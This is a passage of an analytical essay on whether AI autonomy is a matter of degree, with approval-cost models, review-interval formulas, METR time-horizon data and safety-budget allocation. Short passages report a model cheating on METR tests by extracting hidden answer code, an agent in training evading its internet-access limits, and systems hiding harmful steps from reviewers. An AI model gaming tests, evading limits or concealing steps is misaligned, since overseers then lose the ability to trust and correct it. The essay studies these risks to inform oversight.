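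Grace grants that a partly consistent system might face some pressure to make itself more consistent, which could take it across the threshold without anybody's help, but she doubts that this always works. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to both oranges and pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

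Grace leaves open whether the middle of the spectrum is safe. She says people may not be very far along it, yet already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. She concludes that nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires, or how strongly economic and technical pressures push systems towards that amount. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also treats agency and power-seeking as matters of degree.

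*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a response to Grace, accepts that pseudo-agents are possible but expects them to be only the first generation of general AI, which people develop themselves. It expects later superintelligent systems to be different. Grace and her critic therefore disagree partly about how long AI systems will stay in the middle of the spectrum. A planner could agree with Grace about the systems of the next few years and with her critic about those that follow.

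### Approval for some actions

A company can remove the confirmation step for some actions and keep it for others. Suppose the kettle shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a week: 900 record lookups, 90 refunds and 10 messages to the entire customer list. It gets 1% of each kind wrong. A bad lookup costs £1 in wasted time, a bad refund costs £30, and a bad mass message costs £10,000. An employee who has to approve the actions catches nine mistakes out of ten.

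| Actions that need approval | Share of actions without approval | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | £104 |
| Refunds and mass messages | 90% | £112 |
| Mass messages only | 99% | £136 |
| None | 100% | £1,036 |

The shop can stop checking 99% of the agent's actions and lose only £32 more a week. If it also stops checking the last 1%, which are mass messages, it loses another £900 a week. Danger does jump in this example, but because of one powerful permission, not autonomy in general. If the shop had stopped checking mass messages first, the jump would have come with the first 1% of actions.

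The size of the jump also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the shop could recall a mass message within an hour, a mistake might cost £100 and the jump would almost disappear.

The example assumes that employees check each request equally carefully, whether they see 10 a week or 1,000. In practice, they might check much more carefully when they see only 10, which is another reason to require approval only for the actions that matter most.

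Partial approval answers Osmond and Jego well but is a weaker answer to the first two arguments. An employee can judge a refund by reading it, but might not recognise the harmful step in a long plan from a much more capable system, especially if the system had learned to conceal it.

### A gradual risk with a firm limit

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) combine the two views. They think risk rises as people give up more control, and they reject the highest level of autonomy outright.

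The five levels depend on what the model controls in a program. At the first level, the program only displays the model's text. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and what input to give it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how each changes with autonomy. They judged that risks to privacy, safety and security grow, as do both the benefits and the risks for assistiveness and efficiency. They reasoned about the direction of each change but didn't measure harm at each level of autonomy, so their findings can't show whether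 danger rises gradually or jumps.

Mitchell and colleagues do describe a break in security between the fourth and fifth levels of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the fifth, full autonomy, the agent can write code that opens a breach no developer foresaw. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify this risk. They also recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported over 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

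The paper defines full autonomy, its top level, in two ways that can classify the same coding agent differently. On the five-level scale, a system is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code, which coding agents already do. Elsewhere in the paper, full autonomy means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent working in a properly isolated environment. Under that second definition, whether a coding agent is fully autonomous depends on how well it is isolated, which is a matter of degree.

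A firm limit can make sense even when danger rises gradually. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, but drivers and police need a definite number. Mitchell and colleagues could be right that full autonomy should be banned even if danger doesn't jump at that boundary, and such a ban wouldn't be evidence that it does.

### Experiments that hold the model fixed

The most direct test would be to run the same model with different amounts of autonomy and measure the harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, examining how a model's errors change as it reasons for longer or takes more actions.

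They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is all *bias*. If its answers scatter, much of the error is *variance*. They measured

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence, while one that failed differently each time would have high incoherence, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents.

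The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer, but those questions were also harder. To control for difficulty, they split the attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and those at each coding task by number of actions. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although average scores in the two halves were similar.

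This is some evidence against a simple version of the first threshold argument, in which longer runs bring out a steady pursuit of the wrong goal. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, and the results suggest something similar. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

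But the researchers did not assign run lengths at random, and a model may reason for longer because it has become confused. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so the effect of length depends on why the run is long.

Incoherence also measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. Suppose bias² falls from 6 to 1 while variance falls from 2 to 1. Total error drops from 8 to 2, but incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%. An incoherent failure can still be disastrous if the agent has access to something important. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but they note that an agent often can't do this in the real world because it can't undo an action and try again.

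They also measured bias only on tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe their tasks contained no meaningful error in the stated goal. They worry that when developers state the goal badly, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Bengio and colleagues fear this case most. The tested models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Most importantly for the threshold question, the study didn't vary permissions or supervision. No published experiment seems to hold the model and task fixed, change who has to approve what, and measure the resulting harm. Anthropic's risk and autonomy scores can't replace such an experiment, because they cover different jobs with different safeguards.

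Rare disasters are hard to study even with a good experiment. If one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, researchers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They might also learn nothing from tests below a threshold in autonomy about what happens above it. Researchers could find a jump in ordinary failures fairly easily, but they can't currently determine by experiment whether catastrophic risk jumps.

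### A threshold is not a second world

The proposed thresholds also divide the same systems differently. The table below applies them to four of the refund designs, assuming that the model's developers trained it partly on people's approval, as is common.

| Proposed threshold | Single model call | Fixed chain | Supervised loop | Long-running manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consistent, far-reaching goal | Below | Below | Below | Above only if it pursues long-term profit |
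| Training that rewards effects on people | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| A loop without confirmation | Below | Below | Above for messages, below for payments | Above |
| Writing and running new code | Below | Below | Below | Below |

A planner who wants a threshold has to choose one of these rows, and none of them exactly matches the split between the services world and the agents world. The first row comes closest, because the agents world is about open-ended goals. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can infer a system's goals from a list of its tools.

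If planners knew where the threshold was, they would need to measure how close AI systems were to it and have safeguards in effect before systems reached it. Some of that work concerns systems that are still well below the threshold. A town beside a river plans for floods in a similar way. It measures the water level and how fast it is rising, then decides how high to build the wall, rather than assigning probabilities to a dry world and a flooded world and preparing for each separately.

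A defender of the two-way split could reply that if research on controlling very capable agents is slow, funders have to start long before anyone builds such agents. This is a good reason to pay for that research now. How much to pay depends on how close systems are to the threshold and how quickly they are approaching it. Funders can't learn either from a single probability for the agents world.

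If the position of the threshold is unknown, a planner's estimate of the danger may rise gradually even though the danger itself jumps. Imagine a scale of autonomy from 0 to 10, with expected harm of 1 unit below the threshold and 101 units above it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, a system at level *a* has a chance of *a*/10 of being above it, so its expected harm is

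1 + 100 × a/10 = 1 + 10a.

That comes to 31 units at level 3 and 41 at level 4, and every further level adds another 10. So a planner who is sure there is a cliff, but has no idea where, should treat each step towards it as adding to the risk.

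## Will partial autonomy last?

A planner could accept that most AI systems today are partially autonomous and still ignore them. If these systems are only a brief stage on the way to fully autonomous agents, safety work aimed at them may be out of date before anyone finishes it.

### The pressure towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that people can't keep AI safe for long by refusing to let it act. A *tool AI* only works out answers and leaves people to act on them, as a map app suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern expects agents to beat tools because agents act faster and learn better.

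If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, better software can never make the program more than twice as fast. As AI gets faster, removing the person would save a larger share of the time. Suppose an agent takes nine minutes to prepare a refund and an employee takes one minute to approve it. Removing the employee would save 10% of the time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the employee would save more than half of that.

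People can also become the weaker half of the team. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left more of the moves to the program but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. So partial autonomy in chess was useful for roughly a decade and then mostly ended.

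Gwern argues that a system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. Suppose a system has to find a metal's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each experiment shows only whether the metal melts at one temperature. The system needs roughly a thousand experiments to get within about a degree if the temperatures are picked at random, but only ten if it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo gained from choosing its own actions in a similar way. It reached a professional standard by learning from records of human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

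Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions. He notes that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when not to act. The proof considers only performance and leaves out the harm from accidents.

Many of Gwern's examples involve choices that do little harm. A program that decides which part of a photo to examine, or which data to train on next, is acting in his sense, but it can't spend money or email customers. His point about learning therefore gives developers a strong reason to let systems make choices during training, and a weaker one to let the finished product act without approval. He concedes that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, although he thinks there will always be pressure to use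 them.

### Drexler on value and strategy

Drexler denied that self-modifying general agents offer any compelling extra value. Customers want jobs done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. A collection of services could do these jobs and take on new ones, so nobody needs to put every ability into a single agent that rewrites itself.

He also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He agreed that an organisation that waits for a person to decide will lose in missile defence or high-speed trading, but he called such decisions tactical. In strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, the criteria are less clear, and quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. In an emergency, that person could choose by instinct or could already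 have approved a plan that allows a fast response. For example, American officials spend years on nuclear strategy, but the strategy provides for immediate retaliation.

Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. Gwern explains why AI systems would take over carrying out tasks, while Drexler explains why people might keep control of what the tasks are for. If both are right, partial autonomy could last a long time, with people making fewer but larger decisions.

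The menu is the weak point in Drexler's argument. Choosing from it gives a person little control if an AI system wrote all the options and the person can't judge them. Gwern warns that a summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, and that users check less as they come to trust a system. The line between tactics and strategy can also move. If rival shops let AI change their prices every hour, an owner who approves prices once a week is too slow, and pricing becomes tactical.

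Drexler thought people would probably build general, self-modifying agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people want to build them. But he was arguing about whether such agents would be worth building.

### How often is it worth checking?

Neither writer works out how much supervision an agent should have as it becomes more reliable. In a simple model of this problem, the agent works in steps and a person checks its work after every *n* steps.

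- Each check costs *c* minutes.
- Each step goes wrong with probability *p*.
- Every step that the agent takes after an error takes *d* minutes to undo.

One check costs *c*/*n* for each step it covers. The chance of an error between two checks is about *pn*. An error is equally likely at any point, so on average about *n*/2 more steps follow before anyone notices. The expected cost of undoing them is *pn* × *dn*/2 for the whole interval, or *pdn*/2 per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

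c/n + pdn/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2c/(pd)).

This works only while *pn* is small enough that two errors rarely fall between the same two checks. Computer engineers use a similar rule to decide how often to save progress during a long calculation, but no published study seems to have applied it to supervising AI agents.

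In the table below, a check takes 5 minutes and each step takes 1 minute to undo. The last column gives the run length at which half of unchecked runs would contain an error.

| Chance of error per step | Best interval between checks | Cost per step | Length at which half of runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 steps | 6 seconds | About 690 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 320 steps | 1.9 seconds | About 6,900 steps |
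| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.6 seconds | About 69,000 steps |

If an agent makes a hundred times fewer errors, its owner should wait ten times as long between checks. Autonomy grows with reliability, but there is no error rate at which checking suddenly becomes unnecessary.

The pressure Gwern describes returns if the checker has to read everything. Suppose reading adds 6 seconds for each step the agent has taken. The addition is the same however rarely the checks come, so the best interval between them doesn't change. But with the most reliable agent in the table, reading would take ten times as long as everything else. Its owner would be tempted to read only a sample, or to have another AI system do the reading.

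The model doesn't work for irreversible harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the loss is the same whether someone checks ten steps later or a thousand. Because this loss doesn't depend on *n*, the formula leaves it out and gives the same long interval, even though it may be the largest loss. Someone has to check before the agent acts. If a check takes 5 minutes and always catches the error, it is worthwhile whenever *p* times the loss is more than 5 minutes of work. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that means any loss above about 83 hours of work. At 1 in 100,000, the loss has to be more than four years of one person's work. Better agents would therefore need approval for far fewer actions, but a hospital would still want someone to approve the deletion of its records.

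Developers can also make some approvals unnecessary without a better model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in an email or web page. The paper's agent tracks which information it can trust. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On one set of tests, this design needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier secure agent. The design protects against attackers but not against the agent's own mistakes, so it removes only one of the reasons for asking a person for approval.

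### How much can agents do alone?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster than a person would. METR found this measure useful because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

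Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that she had predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already reached about 12 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027.

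A tenfold rise in the horizon justifies less than a tenfold rise in autonomy. In the model of review above, errors per step would fall to a tenth, but the best interval between checks would grow only about threefold. An AI model also fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so few people would want to leave it unsupervised for that long.

The measurements are also becoming less reliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contains few very long tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model of review assumes that a check reveals the error, which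 would be false for a system that learned to pass checks without doing the work. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates of this length based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

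Some of this gap comes from different ways of measuring time. METR uses the time a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The benchmark tasks are also tidier, because a computer has to be able to score them. The charts could therefore be right about tidy tasks and still mislead anyone who applies them to messy ones, though Naam concludes that they are wrong. If his figures are roughly correct, companies have a practical reason to keep people involved, because an agent that fails at one in five 15-minute jobs needs frequent checking.

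### What people still contribute

The usage data fit Drexler's division between strategy and tactics fairly well. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for expert users, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions met the study's strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and dates, but experts may have differed in other ways. In April 2026, coding still seemed to be at the stage where a knowledgeable person improves the result, as chess was in the early 2000s.

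More recently, Infobae's Spanish-language news article *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) described an investigation that METR carried out inside Anthropic from August to October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Yet the company told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, and less through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

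If METR is right, partly autonomous systems have already sped up AI research considerably, and they may be helping to end the period of partial autonomy. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that by a naive extrapolation, we are less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He adds that companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

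### Companies can take autonomy back

In 2026, companies also reduced what their agents could do. After the July incident in which many of its agents acted together, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a pause in other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Without tools, these models would be much closer to Gwern's tool AI. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that safety concerns had led OpenAI to abandon plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

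These decisions support Gwern's concession that fear of disaster can slow the spread of agents, and they fit Feng and colleagues' argument that developers choose how much autonomy to allow. But they don't show that the pressure has gone. The training pauses were temporary and made by individual companies, and a company that pauses alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. AI executives have called for a joint slowdown, which could ease that pressure if they kept to it. METR estimated that in October, after these pauses had begun, Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the earlier pace.

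Partial autonomy will probably end at different times for different kinds of work. Trading firms have already removed people from many individual decisions because speed is so valuable to them. People have reason to keep approving actions for much longer where the consequences are irreversible, and Drexler's argument suggests that they will keep control of strategic decisions longest. A single forecast date for "autonomous AI" would hide these differences.

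### Short and long lead times

How much the length of the middle period matters to a safety project depends on how long the project takes. The times in the table below are invented, and the middle period starts when the project does.

| Work | Time needed | If the middle lasts two years | If the middle lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that large payments need approval | 3 months | 21 months of use | Nearly 10 years of use |
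| An industry standard for auditing partly autonomous agents | 3 years | Arrives a year late | 7 years of use |
| A way to supervise agents whose work people can't judge | 6 years | Arrives four years late | Ready four years early |

In either case, the payment rule is worth having, and research on supervising very capable agents should start early. Delaying that research is safe only if the middle period is certain to last well beyond six years, and the evidence does not justify that certainty.

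The auditing standard depends most on the forecast. If the two lengths were equally likely, the standard would be used for an average of three and a half years, but there would be an even chance that it was never used. Publishing a basic version within a few months would reduce that risk, as would writing a standard that still applied to more autonomous agents. If agents started working alone for weeks, it would still be useful to require a record of every action and who authorised it, but no longer useful to require an employee to read every step.

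## When does hedging between two scenarios misallocate effort?

A planner who funds work only for the services scenario and the agents scenario may never fund a standard for auditing partly autonomous agents, because it belongs to neither. That would be a serious mistake if partly autonomous systems cause a lot of harm and only specialised work can reduce it. If research that the planner already funds would reduce the same harm, the omission hardly matters.

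Nobody seems to have published a calculation of how large this mistake could be. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the size of the mistake depends on, so it can't show how much value the AI safety field is losing.

### A budget for three degrees of autonomy

Suppose every AI system has low, medium or high autonomy. A chatbot that drafts replies has low autonomy, a workflow that employees supervise has medium autonomy, and an agent that runs a shop for months has high autonomy. Suppose also that low-autonomy systems cause 20% of the expected harm, medium-autonomy systems cause 50%, and high-autonomy systems cause 30%.

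A funder can pay for three kinds of safety work. Service-directed work might stop people from using chatbots for fraud. Agent-directed work might look for ways to switch off a system that resists. Workflow-directed work might help an employee notice one bad payment among a hundred good ones.

The *coverage* of each kind of work is the share of the harm at a given degree of autonomy that the work could reduce if well funded. A coverage of 1 means the work is relevant to all of that harm, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

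| Kind of work | Coverage at low autonomy | Coverage in the middle | Coverage at high autonomy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service-directed | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Agent-directed | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Workflow-directed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The weight in the last column is the average coverage, with each degree counting according to its share of the harm. For service-directed work, it is

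0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35.

The model also needs diminishing returns. Suppose that spending *x* on work with weight *w* produces a value of *w*√*x*, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the last pound does equal good in all three areas. The last pound adds *w*/(2√*x*), which is equal across the areas when √*x* is proportional to *w*, so spending should be proportional to *w*². The squared weights are 0.1225, 0.2025 and 0.36, which give the budget in the first row of the next table.

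A two-scenario planner has no middle column, so they have to assign the harm from supervised workflows to the other two. If they split it evenly, the services world gets 45% of the total harm and the agents world gets 55%. The weights are then 0.45, 0.55 and 0.20, which produces a very different budget.

| Plan | Service-directed | Agent-directed | Workflow-directed | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
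| Best possible | 17.9% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Two scenarios | 37.2% | 55.5% | 7.3% | 86% |

The two-scenario planner loses about 14% of the attainable value. Because returns diminish, the share of money wasted is larger. A planner with the best budget could have done as much good with about 74% of the money.

### Where the loss comes from

Now suppose that low-autonomy systems cause 40% of the harm, those in the middle cause 10%, and highly autonomous ones cause 50%. Splitting the middle evenly again gives 45% and 55%, so the two-scenario planner chooses the same budget as before, but this time loses less than 1% of the attainable value. Once the middle is split, the two cases have the same percentages, so the planner can't tell which one they are in.

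The loss can disappear even when half of the harm is in the middle. With the earlier harm shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, this happens if service-directed and agent-directed work each have a coverage of 0.5 in the middle and workflow-directed work has a coverage of 0.2 everywhere. Each type of work's coverage in the middle is then the average of its coverages at the two ends, so the planner's weights and budget are correct.

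In general, the amount by which the planner underestimates a weight is

(share of harm in the middle) × (coverage in the middle − average coverage at the ends).

For workflow-directed work in the original example, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the planner gives it a weight of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.6.

The claim that hedging between two scenarios misallocates effort depends on the assumption that some work is useful mainly for systems between them. It doesn't follow just because AI systems vary by degree, or even because most harm comes from systems in the middle.

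People can reasonably disagree about this assumption. A method for spotting hidden instructions in an email protects both a supervised workflow and a long-running agent, and if most safety work is like that, a two-scenario plan will fund it anyway. But some problems do seem specific to systems between services and agents. An employee who approves a hundred payments a day may stop reading them. This problem doesn't arise with a chatbot that only drafts text or an agent that never asks for approval. Research on how to keep that employee alert would help a lot with the systems in between and very little with others. No study seems to have estimated how widely any kind of AI safety work applies across these systems, so planners on both sides are guessing.

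The loss also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the fourth root of spending, so that extra money soon adds little, the original loss of 14% falls to about 6%. If value grows with spending to the power of three quarters, the loss rises to about 23%. When returns diminish slowly, the best plan concentrates spending on the best work, so a planner who has picked the wrong work loses more.

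### Services and agents can coexist

Hedging is most useful when only one of the possible futures can happen. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might hire a tent in case of rain and parasols in case of hot sun, expecting to need only one of them. But a shopkeeper who insures against both theft and fire isn't hedging between alternatives, because both could happen in the same year.

AI services and agents can both be in use at once, as Drexler expected, just as a shop can face both theft and fire. On the same day, the kettle shop could use a fixed chain for small refunds and a highly autonomous agent for ordering stock.

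A planner who treats services and agents as rival futures, when both already exist, can badly misallocate a safety budget. Suppose services cause 40 units of harm a year and agents cause 60. Each kind of safety work reduces only one of these harms, and its benefit grows with the square root of spending, so the best budget is proportional to the squares of the harms. That gives services 31% of the money. But suppose the planner notices that most AI products are services and assigns the services future a probability of 80%. Weighting the harms by probability reduces them to 32 and 12, and squaring those numbers gives services 88%. The resulting budget achieves about 19% less benefit than the best one.

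The 80% was a reasonable estimate of the share of products that are services. The planner's mistake was to use it as the probability that agents would cause no harm.

When services and agents coexist, they also create harms that fit neither scenario. A criminal's agent could use one company's translation service and another's voice service to defraud people in twenty languages. Each service would be doing a bounded job, and the agent would be much less dangerous without them.

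Waiting is also less useful when the two scenarios can coexist. A funder who hedges between mutually exclusive futures can move all the money once one of them arrives, but won't get that chance if services and agents both remain in use.

Some outcomes are exclusive, as a defender of the two-way split could point out. If AI systems permanently escape human control, people won't carry on buying services as before. But funders have to pay to prevent that outcome beforehand, while services and agents are both in use and both causing harm.

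Hedging works better for the question of how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of research meant to cover many scenarios, from those in which safety is easy to those in which it is extremely difficult. The problem can't be both, and its difficulty is largely an unknown fact about the technology that researchers can't choose.

### Autonomy is partly a choice

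In decision theory, a *state of the world* is something that affects a decision but that the decision maker can't control. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023), a survey of methods for decisions with several objectives, defines it this way. For the couple, the weather is a state of the world and the tent is a choice.

A two-scenario plan treats autonomy as outside anyone's control, although developers, customers and governments can all change it. Some of the money could therefore go towards influencing their decisions.

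Suppose AI systems will cause 100 units of harm if companies remove most approval steps and 40 if they keep them, and both scenarios are equally likely. A campaign that makes companies five percentage points more likely to keep the approval steps prevents 0.05 × 60 = 3 units of harm on average. A research project that would reduce the harm from unsupervised agents by 5% prevents 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 units on average, because it helps in only one of the two scenarios. With these invented numbers, the campaign is the better use of money, but someone who only prepares for each scenario would never consider it.

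Safety research can also change how much autonomy companies allow. Software that lets an employee check an agent's work in seconds gives the company less reason to stop checking. Research that makes agents more reliable might instead lead companies to leave them unsupervised. The allocation model leaves out these effects because its shares of harm stay fixed whatever the funder pays for.

How much an AI system's autonomy is a choice depends on who is planning. A small charity has almost no influence over how the largest AI companies set up their agents, and might sensibly treat those decisions as outside its control. The companies shouldn't, because they make the decisions. A government is somewhere in between, since it can require approval for some actions but can't control what people do with software from abroad.

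### What crude categories cost in other fields

Researchers in other fields have studied the effects of replacing a scale with a few categories. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how much information researchers lose when they split a scale in two.

To apply his figures to AI incidents, suppose a researcher gives each of 80 incidents a detailed autonomy score and tests whether more autonomous systems do more damage. If the true correlation is 0.30, which psychologists would call medium, the test has a 78% chance of detecting it. If the researcher replaces the scores with "low" and "high", split at the average, the chance falls to 57%. Detailed scores would give the same 57% chance with only 50 incidents, so using two labels is equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80. The two labels explain about 64% of the variation in damage that the detailed scores could explain.

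The loss grows as the dividing line moves away from the average. The labels keep 44% of the explained variation when the line is one standard deviation away, and 27% when it is one and a half away. Researchers sometimes put the line near one end so that only clear-cut cases count. Cohen mentions psychiatric studies that treated a symptom as present only if it was severe. Counting only the most independent AI systems as agents also puts the line near one end.

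Cohen's figures assume bell-shaped data and a straight-line relationship. He accepts that splitting a scale can strengthen a correlation if the relationship has a step in it. A sharp jump in danger would therefore help the case for two categories, if researchers divided the scale at the jump. Even then, Cohen would keep the detailed scores and fit a curve to them. Researchers would also need those scores to locate the jump.

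This is mainly a warning about collecting data. A funder could record autonomy in fine detail and still run only two grant programmes.

Decision analysts face a problem closer to dividing a budget when, as they often must, they replace a quantity that could take any value, such as the amount of oil in a field, with a few representative values. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, tested several ways of doing this on 78 distributions of different shapes.

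One method estimates the mean and variance from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, using weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. On average, its estimate of the mean was wrong by 0.02%, and its estimate of the variance, which measures how spread out the values are, by less than 0.5%. Another popular method draws a triangle through the lowest, most likely and highest values, and its estimate of the mean was wrong by about 96% on average.

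A simple plan can therefore be very accurate if its few categories are well chosen. A plan built around a pure services world and a pure agents world is less promising, because the accurate method gives most of the weight to the middle, while several of the worst rely on the extremes. According to *Reexamining Discrete Approximations*, most methods use three values, and five is not uncommon.

Two values can also work if they are equally likely and lie one standard deviation above and below the mean, because they then have the same mean and variance as the original distribution. But these values are usually well inside the range, while the two-scenario planner picks the ends.

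Keefer and Bodily also tried the percentile method on lopsided distributions, in which a few very large values dominate. As the distributions became more lopsided, the method's underestimate of the variance grew from less than 0.1% to 77%. Harm from AI could well be this lopsided, since one disaster might outweigh a million small mistakes. Adding a third category in the middle wouldn't solve that problem.

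They also warn against relying on a standard three-value method when a decision depends on whether a quantity passes some critical level. Analysts should then describe the range around that level especially carefully. So if danger does jump at a threshold, planners need more detail about systems near it, which a contrast between two extremes doesn't provide.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

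Robert Lempert, who studies decisions under uncertainty at the research organisation RAND, would start with the plan and then look for scenarios. In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (2012), he argues that a useful scenario is a short summary of the conditions in which a proposed policy would fail.

*Scenario discovery* is a way to find those conditions with a computer. Bryant and Lempert set it out in a 2010 paper, *Thinking inside the box*, and Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* is a short guide. The analyst uses a model to test the plan in many possible futures, marks those where it does badly, and searches for a simple description of what they have in common. A good description is understandable and covers most of the failures but few of the successes.

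The allocation model is small enough to calculate by hand. The table below shows how much value the two-scenario plan loses in 12 possible futures. The rows vary the share of harm that comes from the middle, with the rest divided so that the planner still sees 45% and 55%. The columns vary how well workflow-directed work covers the middle. All other coverages stay as in the original example.

| Share of harm in the middle | Coverage of 0.2 | Coverage of 0.6 | Coverage of 1 |
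|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 11.2% | 23.7% |

Suppose the funder regards a loss of more than 5% as a failure. The plan then fails in five of the 12 futures. A simple rule identifies four of these failures and includes no successes: at least half of the harm is in the middle, and workflow-directed work covers at least 60% of that harm. Lowering "half" to 30% includes all five failures, but also one success.

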